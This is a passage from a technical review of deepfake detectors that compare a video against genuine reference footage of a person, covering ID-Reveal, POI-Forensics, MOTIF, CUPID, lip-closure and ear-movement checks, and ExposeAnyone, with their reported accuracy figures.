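The 2020 detector did far worse here than in its own tests. Agarwal and colleagues reported 93.2% accuracy on DFD, but they divided each actor's videos at random, so the reference set could include the same scene as a test video, filmed by a second camera. When Cozzolino and colleagues tested the detector on FaceForensics++, with reference and test footage from the same recording, its AUC on uncompressed face swaps rose to 97%. This supports the suspicion that shared footage had inflated the original results.

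ID-Reveal also detected fakes made with First Order Motion Model, a generator released after the other two, with an AUC of 94% on 160 fakes. In a small test on YouTube videos of Nicolas Cage, three genuine clips were closest to the reference video and four deepfakes were further away. A comedian imitating Cage was much closer than the deepfakes. A deepfake that put Cage's face on this comedian was also closer than the ordinary fakes, though the detector still caught it. One comedian is weak evidence, but the result fits the expectation that a skilled mimic leaves a smaller mismatch.

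### POI-Forensics: adding the voice

ID-Reveal analyses only the picture, while POI-Forensics, first released in 2022 and revised in 2023, also analyses the sound. Its face network receives 25 cropped images from each three-second segment instead of face-model coefficients. Its voice network receives a spectrogram, an image of how the energy at each frequency changes over time. Cozzolino and colleagues train the two networks with three versions of the loss above: one for the face, one for the voice and one for the sum of their similarities. The joint version encourages each network to compensate for the other's weaknesses.

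To check a segment, the detector finds the most similar segment in the reference set. It then calculates how many standard deviations this similarity is above or below the mean for the person's own genuine videos. Suppose a politician's genuine segments have a mean similarity of −40 to their closest match in another genuine video, with a standard deviation of 5. A questioned segment with a similarity of −60 is four standard deviations below the mean. The detector does this for the face, the voice and the two together, and keeps the lowest of the three results, so a normal face cannot make up for a suspicious voice. It then averages the results over all the video's segments and compares the average with a threshold based on the chosen false alarm rate.

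Cozzolino and colleagues tested each part separately on fakes of more than 140 people. The table gives the AUC.

| What is wrong with the video | Face | Voice | Face and voice jointly | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake face, the person's own voice | 78.3% | 49.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Fake face, another person's voice | 73.1% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Genuine face, fake voice | 49.5% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 90.9% |
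| Fake face and fake voice | 70.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 97.5% |
| Average | 67.9% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 88.9% |

When the voice in a fake doesn't match the real person's, a detector can identify the fake far more reliably from the voice than from the face. If a face swap keeps the performer's own voice, detecting it amounts to ordinary speaker recognition, which is easier than recognising someone's facial movements. The cloned voices came from SV2TTS, a system published in 2018, so the results may not apply to current voice cloning.

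The combined detector does worse than the face network alone when the face is fake but the voice is the person's own, because the voice then adds only noise. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the combined detector detects 96% of videos in which both face and voice are fake, but 37% of those in which only the face is fake.

Cozzolino and colleagues also tested how distinctive the embeddings are. They stored 100 segments per person and had the software identify the speaker in new segments. Using both face and voice, it was right 91% of the time with ten candidates and 73% with 200. With 200 candidates and only face or only voice, accuracy was 50%. Guessing among 200 people would be right 0.5% of the time, so the embeddings carry a lot of information about identity, but among a few hundred people the closest match is often someone else.

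Longer videos help make up for this. A single three-second segment was enough to detect face swaps perfectly. For reenactments, the AUC rose from about 70% with one segment to 80% after about 20 seconds, then levelled off.

In the main comparison, POI-Forensics reached an average AUC of 94.6% on four deepfake collections and 93.9% on compressed copies, while ID-Reveal reached 87.0% and 84.0%, respectively. Most of the difference comes from FakeAVCeleb, where POI-Forensics scored 94.1% and ID-Reveal 70.2%. That collection contains many cloned voices, which ID-Reveal cannot detect. On the other three collections, the gap was at most four points for the higher-quality videos.

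Other researchers obtained much lower scores with the published networks. *Referee* (Boo, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports an AUC of 70.5% for POI-Forensics and 62.4% for ID-Reveal on KoDF, a collection of Korean deepfakes, compared with 89.9% and 87.6% in the comparison by Cozzolino and colleagues. One likely reason is that Boo and colleagues tested only fakes driven by a sound recording, not face swaps, which both detectors catch more easily. On FaceForensics++, they measured 81.3% for ID-Reveal but only 51.3%, close to guessing, for POI-Forensics. That collection has just one video of each person, and POI-Forensics is designed to use at least ten reference videos.

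Boo and colleagues' own detector, Referee, also compares a video with genuine footage but needs only a few seconds of that footage. It scored 99.4% on the Korean fakes but 79.8% on FaceForensics++, slightly below ID-Reveal. Unlike the other detectors in this section, Referee was trained on fakes, so some of its success may come from learning the traces that synthesis leaves.

### MOTIF: allowing for a person's normal variation

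MOTIF, which Affatato and colleagues released in October 2026, returns to face-model coefficients and does not use the voice. Its main branch processes the whole face in three-second (75-frame) windows, and a transformer turns each window into an embedding of 192 numbers. Training hides half of each window in blocks of 15 frames so that the network cannot rely on a single distinctive moment.

The loss also computes a separate term for each of the same person's clips and averages them, whereas the loss in POI-Forensics adds up the clips' similarities. Every clip therefore has to lie near the anchor, and one close match is no longer enough. Khosla and colleagues compared the two versions on a standard set of labelled photographs. Averaging separate terms led to 78.7% of images being classified correctly, against 67.4% for adding up similarities. The advantage may not carry over to people, whose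 movements can change considerably from one occasion to another.

MOTIF accounts for that variation when it compares a video with the reference set. A person's genuine embeddings vary widely in some directions, for example because recording conditions and spoken content differ, and very little in others. A difference in a direction where they vary little is therefore much stronger evidence of a fake than an equal difference in a direction where they vary widely.

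Suppose that a politician's embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.2 in one direction and 0.05 in another. A questioned clip that differs from a reference clip by 0.2 in the first direction is one standard deviation away, which is unremarkable. A clip that differs by the same amount in the second direction is four standard deviations away. An ordinary similarity measure treats the two clips alike. MOTIF avoids this by rescaling each embedding z:

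ω(z) = Σ^(−1/2) z / ‖Σ^(−1/2) z‖

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference embeddings, which records how much they vary in each direction and how these variations are related. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks the directions in which the person's embeddings vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. The division then gives every embedding a length of 1. The similarity of two rescaled embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. A small reference set gives only a rough estimate of Σ because the embeddings have 192 dimensions.

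A video's score is the highest similarity between any of its windows and any reference window. A genuine video can therefore score well even if the person behaves unusually for part of it. But a long genuine speech also scores well if a forger changes only one sentence, because the untouched windows still match the reference set. A user who suspects such an edit would have to check the speech passage by passage.

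The table gives the AUC of the whole-face branch alone. Affatato and colleagues calculated it separately for each person and then took the average.

| Collection | Face swaps | Reenactments | Lip-sync fakes | All fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TIMIT | 100.0% | none | none | 100.0% |
| FakeAVCeleb | 92.6% | none | 58.3% | 86.2% |
| DeepSpeak | 99.5% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| KoDF | 97.5% | 86.8% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

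The average over the four collections is 92.9%. The DeepSpeak result is the most relevant to current fakes, because DeepSpeak's makers used recent generators and paired people who look alike. Lip-sync fakes range from easy to detect to almost undetectable, and the full detector adds a second branch for the mouth. A version given only the face-shape coefficients did almost as well, so the scores do not show that the detector relies mainly on movement.

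### CUPID: comparing skin instead of movement

A network can also recognise people it never trained on by the surface of their faces. *CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026), which the same group at the Politecnico di Milano published four months before MOTIF, compares the face's colours, markings and shading and ignores movement.

The software fits a 3D face model to a frame and flattens the face's surface into a picture called a texture map, much as a cartographer flattens a globe. Each position on the map corresponds to the same part of the face, such as the tip of the nose, whichever way the person is looking. The network learns to fill in squares that the software has hidden from the map and, at the same time, to place maps of the same person close together. To check a video, it compares ten frames with the reference set and keeps the best match.

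The tests exclude lip-sync fakes because these leave most of the face unchanged. The table compares the detector's AUC with that of POI-Forensics run without sound, again averaged over people.

| Detector and video quality | DF-TIMIT | FakeAVCeleb | DeepSpeak | KoDF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, original | 100.0% | 90.0% | 88.1% | 78.9% | 89.3% |
| CUPID, compressed | 100.0% | 87.5% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 86.1% |
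| POI-Forensics, original | 89.6% | 78.6% | 71.8% | 83.5% | 80.9% |
| POI-Forensics, compressed | 89.5% | 78.3% | 69.0% | 82.7% | 79.9% |

CUPID is better on three of the four collections and takes 0.16 seconds per video instead of five. It can also produce a map of where a face differs from the person's usual appearance. These maps were consistently brighter for fakes than for genuine videos, often around the eyes, nose and mouth.

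Affatato and colleagues suggest that CUPID does poorly on KoDF because VoxCeleb2 contains few Korean faces. This cannot be the whole explanation, since POI-Forensics and MOTIF were also trained on VoxCeleb2 and did better on KoDF. MOTIF's whole-face branch reached 97.5% on KoDF's face swaps and 86.8% on its reenactments. MOTIF discards skin colour and texture, so detectors that rely on texture may be more sensitive to unrepresentative training faces.

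CUPID may also have done well on DeepSpeak either because the generators failed to reproduce each person's skin or because they left flaws that would look wrong on anybody. A version of CUPID that learned only to fill in hidden squares, without learning to tell people apart, did slightly better than the full detector on compressed DeepSpeak videos (81.8% against 79.2%). Affatato and colleagues think small inconsistencies in the image matter more when a fake preserves identity well. To that extent, CUPID behaves like an artifact-based detector, even though it never trained on fakes.

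## How can it catch a fake that changes only the mouth?

Most of a lip-sync fake is genuine video of the person of interest, so much of it matches the reference set. Affatato and colleagues measured the effect on two earlier detectors. On FakeAVCeleb, POI-Forensics without sound had an AUC of 81.6% for face swaps but 52.8% for lip-sync fakes, where guessing would give 50%. ID-Reveal fell from 68.9% to 59.7%. On DeepSpeak, POI-Forensics fell from 94.9% to 43.4%, which is worse than guessing.

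Checking the voice helps only if the voice doesn't match the real person's. A forger with a good clone or a genuine recording can combine a face and a voice that both match the reference set. The remaining evidence is how the face and voice fit together. Some sounds require the same mouth shape from everyone, and individual speakers also habitually move in certain ways when they say certain things.

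### Lips that fail to close

Everyone except ventriloquists has to close their lips fully to make the M, B and P sounds that begin "mother", "brother" and "parent". Linguists call a unit of sound a phoneme and the matching mouth shape a viseme. In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2020) checked how often the two fail to match in lip-sync fakes. They chose M, B and P because the mouth shapes for other sounds vary with emphasis and loudness.

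Software transcribes the speech, a person corrects the transcript, and a second program finds when each sound begins. An analyst then looks at six frames around the start of every M, B or P, and counts the closure as correct if the mouth is fully closed in at least one of them. Because re-encoding a video can shift its sound slightly, the researchers also moved the soundtrack by up to a second in either direction and kept the position that gave the most correct closures. For four fakes from Instagram and YouTube, this raised the share of correct closures from 45.5% to 90.9%.

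The table gives the shares after this correction. The audio-driven fakes show Obama with new speech. The text-edited fakes come from a program that changes a speaker's words when the user edits the transcript.

| Videos | M, B and P sounds | Lips closed |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1,582 | 99.7% |
| Audio-driven fakes | 2,323 | 76.8% |
| Text-edited fakes, long passages | 166 | 18.7% |
| Text-edited fakes, short passages | 57 | 70.2% |
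| Fakes from the web | 66 | 90.9% |

Even a fake with few errors becomes detectable if it is long enough. People produce about 0.7 of these sounds per second, or 21 in 30 seconds. If a fake gets each closure right 90.9% of the time and the errors are independent, it has a 0.909²¹, or about 13%, chance of getting all 21 right. About 87% of such clips would therefore contain at least one error. In tests on 30-second clips, checking by hand caught 97.8% of the audio-driven fakes and 97.4% of the short text edits, while wrongly flagging 4% of genuine clips.

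Agarwal and colleagues also automated the check in two ways. The first measures brightness along a vertical line through the middle of the mouth. Closed lips give a fairly even skin tone, while an open mouth adds bright teeth and a dark gap. This method was nearly as accurate as a human analyst on 30-second clips, but it became less accurate when the researchers halved the resolution and scaled the video back up, because blurring hides a narrow gap between the lips. The second is a neural network trained only on Obama's mouth. It caught 81.0% of the short text edits, even though they showed other people.

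The lip-closure test works on anybody without a reference set, but developers can also use it to find and correct their generators' mistakes. *Audio2Face-3D* (2025) scores its animation system on how often the lips close for M, B and P. *StreamingTalker* (2025) presents better closure on M and P as an advantage over competing animation models. Both systems animate 3D characters and do not edit video of real people, but makers of lip-sync software could adopt the same measure.

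Datta, Ranga and colleagues (2025), in *PIA*, still found closure errors in several lip-sync videos, though they consider fixed rules inadequate for modern fakes. They extended the check to 14 sounds, including F, for which the lower lip touches the teeth, and O, for which the lips round. Their network learns from examples of fakes to detect mismatches between sound and mouth shape.

Other detectors compare the mouth with all of the speech. Boháček and Farid (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, transcribe the soundtrack, lip-read the silent video, and measure how much the two transcripts differ. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, compare sound and lips frame by frame. They made some of their fakes with other speech by the same person, so that the voice could not be used to identify the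 fake. Their detector caught 93.4% of these when they were made with Wav2Lip, a widely used lip-sync program that had also supplied fakes for training. It caught 82.8% of fakes from VideoReTalking, a generator it had not trained on.

A general rule about mouth movement can even give the wrong result. Chen and Xu (2026) found in *LADDER* that the generator Wav2Lip moves the lips about 39% more than real speakers do, while another generator, IP-LAP, moves them about 31% less. A detector that had learned to treat large movements as suspicious rated IP-LAP's fakes as more genuine than real video.

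### Ears that move with the jaw

A person's ears change shape slightly when their jaw moves. Lip-sync software replaces the mouth but leaves the ears alone, so the ears still move with the original speech. Agarwal and Farid (2021) built a detector based on this mismatch between ears and mouth in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Aural and Oral Dynamics*. "Aural" here refers to the ear and "oral" to the mouth.

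The detector tracks three parts of one ear: the outer rim, the lobe and the small flap in front of the ear canal. It measures the horizontal and vertical movement of each part, which gives six signals. It then correlates each signal with the distance between the lips and with the loudness of the speech, using the same formula as the 2019 detector. This gives 12 correlations for a ten-second clip.

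Agarwal and Farid collected 64 YouTube videos of Joe Biden, Angela Merkel, Donald Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, about 34 minutes in total. They simulated fakes for training by combining the ear movements from one clip with the mouth movements and sound from another, so they didn't need lip-sync software. In these simulated fakes, the ear movements no longer correlated with the mouth movements and sound. For testing, they added 24 lip-sync fakes made with a neural network and three from the web.

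The correlations in genuine videos differ from person to person. As Trump speaks more loudly, the flap in front of his ear canal tends to move strongly in one horizontal direction, while for the other three people it moves weakly in the opposite direction. A separate model for each person should therefore work better than a shared one, and using separate models raised the average test AUC from 84% to 87%. On the 24 generated fakes, a personal model raised the AUC for Biden from 78% to 97% but lowered it for Merkel from 90% to 85%. The personal models scored 98% on their own training data, so they had probably adapted too closely to a few minutes of footage. On the three web fakes, they reached only 76% to 77%.

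The method also takes a lot of manual work. Someone has to mark 35 points on the ear in the first frame, then correct the tracking when it fails, which happened four or five times per video. Long hair or a large turn of the head can hide the ear completely.

Ears can help detect face swaps too, because the software usually leaves the performer's ears in place. Agarwal and Farid compared the shape of Tom Cruise's right ear with the ears in 12 other photographs of him and in two images from a well-known series of TikTok deepfakes of him. On their scale, the differences among the genuine ears were at most 0.37, and those for the deepfakes were 0.51 and 0.58.

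### Movements that go with particular words

When Obama opens an address with "Hi, everybody", he tilts his head on "Hi". He does not move his head this way on the many other words that contain the same sounds, so Agarwal, Hu and colleagues (2021) linked movement to whole words in *Watch Those Words*.

The researchers studied Obama, Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris and the talk-show hosts John Oliver and Conan O'Brien. Software transcribes a video and finds the frames in which the person says each word. For those frames and the three on each side, it records 25 measurements: 17 action units, six numbers for the position and angle of the head, and the width and opening of the mouth. It keeps only the range of each measurement, its highest value minus its lowest. If the head's angle varies between 2 and 11 degrees during "Hi", the range is 9 degrees, however fast the person says the word.

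Each person then gets a small classifier for each common word, about 800 on average. The classifier learns from genuine examples of the word and from fakes in which the movement belongs to different speech. It gives a score between 0 for fake and 1 for genuine. A clip's score is the geometric mean of its words' scores, which one very low score reduces more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of about 0.42.

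The classifiers can pick up details that a viewer would hardly notice. Trump rounds his lips and raises his chin when he says "tremendous", and Oliver's cheeks dimple when he says "billion". Fakes made with Wav2Lip lacked these movements.

The table gives the average AUC on ten-second clips. In the dubbed videos, the picture is genuine and only the soundtrack is wrong. The third detector is a version with a classifier for each sound instead of each word.

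| Detector | Dubbed video | Wav2Lip fakes | Lip-sync fakes from the web | Impersonators | Face swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 correlations | 50% | 63% | 60% | 86% | 85% |
| ID-Reveal | 50% | 66% | 61% | 85% | 78% |
| Classifier for each sound | 95% | 96% | 98% | 61% | 58% |
| Classifier for each word | 92% | 94% | 97% | 90% | 87% |

The first two detectors ignore speech, so they classify a dubbed video as genuine. The sound-based version is excellent at detecting mismatches between the mouth and the speech, but poor at recognising impersonators, because their mouth movements match their own words. Only the word-based version does well at both.

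Much of what the word classifiers learn is specific to one person. When Agarwal and colleagues tested Obama's videos with classifiers trained on the other five people, the AUC for Wav2Lip fakes fell from 100% to 68%. For O'Brien it fell from 88% to 56%.

The word-based detector's classifiers had trained on dubbed videos and Wav2Lip fakes of the same people, so its 94% on lip-sync fakes does not show how well it would detect fakes from a new generator. The web fakes are better evidence because none of them were in the training data, but they cover only Obama, Trump and Biden, with about an hour of Obama, five minutes of Trump and seven of Biden. The researchers tested the method only in English, and it ignores any word for which it has no classifier.

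Training on fakes can also make it hard to tell what a detector relies on. Referee, the detector by Boo and colleagues, uses a single network to check whether the lips fit the speech and whether the speaker matches a short reference clip. When they removed the reference speaker's identity information, the AUC on FakeAVCeleb fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%, so the network had other ways to recognise those fakes. It may have used an accidental difference in how the dataset's clips were made. Chen and Xu note that the fake clips begin with a short silence that separates them from genuine clips almost perfectly.

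### ExposeAnyone: predicting expressions from speech

ExposeAnyone, by Shiohara and colleagues, learns the link between speech and expression without training on any fakes or needing a separate classifier for each word. Its diffusion model, a type of generator that learns to recover data from random noise, produces facial expressions to go with a recording of speech. The detector uses the model's prediction errors as evidence.

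The software first describes each frame of an eight-second clip by 53 numbers from a 3D morphable model, 50 for expression and three for the jaw, after separating them from the shape of the face. At 25 frames a second, a clip becomes a sequence of 200 such lists. Training then mixes the sequence with noise:

zₜ = √aₜ × z + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

Here z is the true sequence, ε is random noise of the same size, and zₜ is the mixture. The step t runs from 1 to 1,000, and aₜ shrinks as t grows, so the mixture is almost pure expression at step 1 and almost pure noise at step 1,000. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the sound, and predicts the noise. Subtracting the correct noise from the mixture recovers the expressions, so to predict the noise well, the network has to learn how faces usually move with speech.

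The general model learns from about 200,000 clips, which need no labels identifying the speaker. To enrol a person, Shiohara and colleagues freeze this model and add an adapter, a small set of new numbers that the network uses in its predictions. They then train only the adapter, using the person's reference set. The adapter has 528,384 adjustable numbers, compared with about 36 million in the general model, so it can learn a person's habits from a few videos without overwriting what the general model has learned about faces.

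The detector can now make two predictions for the same noisy sequence, one with the adapter and one without. Its score is

A = average error with the adapter / average error without it

where the error is the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise. If the video shows the person of interest, the adapter should improve the prediction and lower the ratio. If the movements are not really theirs, the adapter's knowledge of their habits should help less or even make the prediction worse.

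Shiohara and colleagues found that the error with the adapter does not separate real videos from fakes on its own. They tried it on the assumption that a genuine video should be easy to predict, but the error depends too much on what the person says and how they say it. The following invented figures illustrate the problem.

| Clip | Error without adapter | Error with adapter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
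| Genuine, calm statement | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Genuine, heated speech | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Fake, calm statement | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.05 |

With the adapter, the fake has an error of 0.21, less than half that of the genuine heated speech. A detector using the raw error would therefore rate the fake as much more convincing than the speech. The general model's error on the heated speech is similarly high, so dividing by it removes most of the effect of the speech being hard to predict. Both genuine clips then score 0.90, while the fake scores 1.05. In practice, the detector can catch a fake that scores below 1, as long as it scores higher than the person's genuine videos usually do.

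The adapter makes little difference when there is very little noise, because both versions can read the expressions almost directly from the mixture, or when there is too much, because neither has much information to use. The detector therefore uses only steps 201 to 800. It samples 60 steps in this range, tries 64 different random noises at each, and averages the errors over all 3,840 combinations. Processing an eight-second video takes about 46 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and roughly half of that time is spent measuring the face.

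A lip-sync fake should raise the score because the generator produces mouth movements that are plausible for the new sentence but not necessarily the ones this person would make. The brows still follow the old sentence, which may give the model another mismatch to detect. The 53 numbers leave out head movement, so a nod that no longer fits the words has no effect on the score.

Shiohara and colleagues give no separate result for lip-sync fakes, so how well this works on them alone is uncertain. The closest evidence is their test on KoDF, where they excluded face swaps and kept audio-driven fakes and reenactments. The AUC for the two together was 95.3%, and it fell only to 93.4% when they withheld the sound from the model, so most of the detector's success there came from the expressions themselves rather than how well they fitted the speech. The sound could still matter more for lip-sync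 fakes than for reenactments, but we can't tell from a combined figure.

### MOTIF's second look at the lips

Affatato and colleagues approached the problem without sound. MOTIF's main branch can easily miss a change confined to the mouth because it summarises the whole face, so they added a second branch that analyses only the lips.

A 3D morphable model can turn its coefficients back into a surface made of thousands of points. The mouth branch keeps the 968 points on the lips, each with three coordinates, which gives 2,904 numbers per frame. It then subtracts each coordinate's average over the three-second window, which removes the resting shape of the lips and leaves only their movement. Suppose the height of a point on the lower lip is 4, 6 and 8 millimetres in three frames. Subtracting the average of 6 gives −2, 0 and 2. A person with fuller lips but the same movement might have heights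 of 7, 9 and 11, which also become −2, 0 and 2.

A separately trained transformer with the same design as the one in the main branch turns this movement into an embedding, which the detector compares with the reference set as before. To combine the two branches, the detector first scores each reference video against all the others to measure how much the person's genuine videos vary in each branch. It then expresses each of the questioned video's two scores as a number of standard deviations from that branch's average for genuine videos, and takes the mean of the two.

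The table shows what the mouth branch adds for lip-sync fakes.

| Collection | Whole face | Mouth | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 58.3% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| DeepSpeak | 88.0% | 84.3% | 87.5% |
| KoDF | 96.4% | 90.8% | 98.0% |

Adding the mouth branch helps a lot only where the whole-face branch had almost failed. On FakeAVCeleb, the mouth branch alone is slightly better than the combination. On DeepSpeak, whose lip-sync fakes come from newer generators, adding the mouth branch lowers the AUC by half a point. It also lowers the AUC on FakeAVCeleb's face swaps by 1.6 points, so the average over all four collections rises by 0.2 points, from 92.9% to 93.1%.

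Wav2Lip made the lip-sync fakes in both FakeAVCeleb and KoDF, so the genuine footage may better explain why FakeAVCeleb is harder. KoDF has only one scene per person, as Shiohara and colleagues point out, so a person's genuine videos probably resemble one another closely and even a small change to the mouth is noticeable. FakeAVCeleb draws on YouTube interviews, where people's movements likely vary more.

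MOTIF's improvement on FakeAVCeleb is also less certain than it appears in the table. In their final comparison with other detectors, Affatato and colleagues report 63.7% for the combined detector, down from 67.4% in the first analysis, on the same lip-sync fakes at the same video quality. The AUC for all FakeAVCeleb fakes also drops, from 86.8% to 78.8%, and the paper gives no reason. The final comparison has no result for the whole-face branch, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain of about nine points would remain. At either 63.7% or 67.4%, the detector would rate a genuine video as more likely to be fake than a lip-sync fake about a third of the time.

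## Does it measure behaviour or the shape of the face?

Most of the measurements these detectors use contain information about the shape of a person's face as well as how it moves, although papers describe the detectors as recognising movement. For example, more than half of MOTIF's coefficients describe shape. A detector that compared only shape could catch some face swaps, but it would miss a good reenactment or lip-sync fake.

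### Recognising people by movement alone

People differ in their facial behaviour, and the differences last. In *Individual differences in facial expression*, Cohn, Schmidt and colleagues (2002) found that differences in how often people showed positive expressions and how they used particular action units remained stable over 4 to 12 months. Facial behaviour alone identified people about as well as a commercial face recognition program did, although such programs were much weaker in 2002 than they are now.

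Psychologists remove the face's shape entirely by transferring recorded movements to an animated head. In *Identity information content depends on the type of facial movement*, Dobs, Bülthoff and Schultz (2016) animated a single head with several actors' movements and asked viewers to match movements made by the same actor. Viewers did best with conversational movements, worse with emotional expressions from social interactions, and no better than chance with emotional expressions alone. A computer model given the same task showed the same pattern, which suggests conversational movements contain more information about identity. This is encouraging for deepfake detectors, which nearly always analyse people speaking.

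According to the review *On the facilitative effects of face motion on face recognition*, people seem to rely on facial movement only when the still face is uninformative. A network trained to tell people apart could similarly rely on face shape instead of movement, because shape is often the easier clue.

Movement also depends partly on anatomy. The review *Something in the way they move* notes that movement reflects a person's bones and muscles, and that seeing a face move reveals more of its structure. A detector could therefore identify people from their movement without learning anything about their habits.

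### Trump's face with other people's movements

Miao, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Study of detecting behavioral signatures within DeepFake videos*, showed viewers videos with a realistic face that kept Donald Trump's appearance and voice but changed his movements. They also processed the video of his original movements with the same kind of software, so that viewers could not use image flaws to tell it from the altered versions. The 122 viewers, who all knew how Trump speaks, rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much the person in each video was like him.

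The researchers tried three sources of movement:

- Tom Cruise, Barack Obama, Taylor Swift and Emma Watson, each recorded saying something else
- Trump himself, recorded saying something else
- two actors performing the same words as Trump

In all three tests, viewers rated the original movements as significantly more like Trump. About 60% preferred the original to the celebrity versions, and about 70% preferred it to the actors' versions. The exception was Cruise, whose movements did not score significantly lower than Trump's.

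Viewers objected even to Trump's own movements when they belonged to other words, so they may have marked down the celebrities' versions because of the same mismatch. The actors' versions avoid this problem because the actors performed the right words. But fitting another person's movements to Trump's face probably distorts it more than putting his own movements back, even when the same software is used for both. Miao and colleagues limit their conclusion to people with a distinctive speaking style, which Trump has.

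### Software that receives only expressions

Some mixed-reality headsets track the wearer's face to animate an avatar. They send values between 0 and 1 that specify, for example, how far to pull the mouth to the right, rather than a picture of the face. In *FacialMotionID*, Castro, Hanisch and colleagues (2025) used three types of headset to record 116 people making facial expressions and reading out words and nursery rhymes. From the facial values alone, a network identified wearers with 98% accuracy for one headset and 90% for all three types combined, compared with about 2% for guessing.

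Castro and colleagues split the recordings randomly between training and testing for these tests. Each participant repeated every task four or five times per session with each headset, so the network had usually trained on the same person reading the same rhyme minutes apart from the test recording. Castro and colleagues report that the network could also identify people across sessions and types of headset, which is closer to a deepfake detector's task.

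In *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features*, Chapariniya, Vuillecard and colleagues (2025) measured how a change of session affects identifying people from their facial expressions. They fitted a 3D morphable model to video calls by 1,429 people and discarded the coefficients for face shape and head pose, leaving 100 numbers for expression and three for the jaw in each frame. A network trained on these numbers correctly identified about 95% of clips for the 678 speakers whose training and test clips came from the same call, and about 50% for the 751 whose training and test clips came from different calls.

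Even 50% is about 700 times better than guessing among 1,429 people. The gap between the groups could mean that people behave differently from one conversation to the next. It could also mean that the expression numbers still contain traces of the face's shape and the recording conditions. If glasses or a low camera angle cause the same error throughout a call, that error helps the network recognise the person in other clips from that call but makes recognition harder in clips from a different call.

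To investigate this, Chapariniya and colleagues calculated a drift-to-noise ratio for each person who appeared in more than one session:

drift-to-noise ratio = distance between the average shape estimates of different sessions / average variation in the shape estimates within a session

A person's face keeps the same shape from one call to the next, so the distance between the software's average estimates of that shape in two calls should be close to zero. If the averages are 6 units apart and the estimates within each call vary by 3 units, the ratio is 2, so the estimated shape changed twice as much between calls as it normally varies within one.

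The network recognised people with high ratios less often. Chapariniya and colleagues conclude that errors in estimating face shape also distort the expression numbers. Their result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a new camera or different lighting could affect the shape and expression numbers independently.

### What Behavior-Net learned

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether their movement network, Behavior-Net, had simply learned to recognise faces. They compared face swaps with genuine videos of the performer and of the person whose face had been pasted on. The embeddings of the fakes were much closer to the performer's. A face recognition network should place a successful swap closer to the other person, so Behavior-Net was responding to something other than the pasted face.

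They also used genuine videos of 28 actors to check whether the network recognised people or only situations, such as a speech at a podium. Different actors in the same situation had dissimilar embeddings. The embeddings of one actor's videos were most similar when the situation was the same, so the network had learned features that were personal but depended on the setting.

Miao and colleagues object that a face swap keeps the performer's hair and head shape, so the network could have used these to match the fake to the performer. Agarwal and colleagues' partial answer is that the single-frame descriptions Behavior-Net starts from hardly distinguish people, which suggests that the network relied on the sequence of frames. But those descriptions could contain small, consistent differences in appearance that a network could learn to use.

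Reenactments are a better test because they keep the victim's head and hair. The 2020 detector had modest results on them in the comparison by Cozzolino and colleagues, which suggests that Behavior-Net captures some behaviour, but not very reliably.

### MOTIF without shape, and without movement

Affatato and colleagues tested which of MOTIF's coefficients matter. They retrained the whole-face branch with only the shape coefficients, only the expression and head position coefficients, and both. They also trained versions that replaced each frame's coefficients with their average over the clip, which removes all movement. The table gives the AUC averaged over FakeAVCeleb, DeepSpeak and KoDF.

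| Coefficients | Average over the clip | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| Expression and head position | 88.8% | 89.7% |
| All | 89.0% | 90.6% |

Shape alone does almost as well as the full set of features, and movement adds only 0.9 to 1.6 points. The 89.0% the detector achieves without movement is more surprising, because it is supposed to recognise how people move.

With all the coefficients, adding movement raised the AUC on DeepSpeak's reenactments from 87.9% to 90.5%, a larger gain than on the other fakes in that collection. This might be expected, since the performer's movements are the main thing wrong in a reenactment. On KoDF's reenactments, however, movement added only 0.2 points.

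It is also odd that the shape coefficients work better frame by frame than averaged, because the shape of a face does not change during a sentence and averaging should remove errors. Affatato and colleagues conjecture that the shape coefficients capture some of the expression. The software analyses each frame separately, and one frame is often ambiguous. If a mouth looks wide, the person may have a wide mouth or may have a narrower one and be smiling. If the software gets this wrong, part of the smile ends up in the shape coefficients and changes from frame to frame.

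The same confusion could put some of the face's shape into the expression coefficients. This would explain why the two sets give such similar results, and it means that neither row of the table tests shape or behaviour alone.

The conjecture does not fully explain how averages can expose reenactments, which are supposed to show the victim's face. The generators may distort the face, perhaps because they have to guess its three-dimensional shape from a single portrait or because they copy some of the performer's proportions. MOTIF would then be detecting a poor likeness, which a better generator could correct. Alternatively, the average may include a person's habitual expression, such as slightly raised brows. That is behaviour, though not movement, and a performer might not share it. The published results are compatible with both explanations.

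MOTIF's mouth branch is a cleaner test of movement because it subtracts the average position of the lips. Its AUC averages 82.3% on the three collections in the table, which is well below the whole-face branch's but far above chance, even though it uses only the lips. Its results probably still reflect some anatomy, since larger lips tend to make larger movements even after the average is subtracted.

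### Fixing the shape in ExposeAnyone

Shiohara and colleagues tried to separate shape from expression before training ExposeAnyone. Their software starts with an estimate of the face's shape in each frame, replaces these estimates with their average over the whole clip, and then adjusts the expressions to fit that average shape. In the wide-mouth example, the software can no longer record a smile as a change in the mouth's resting width, so it has to record it as an expression.

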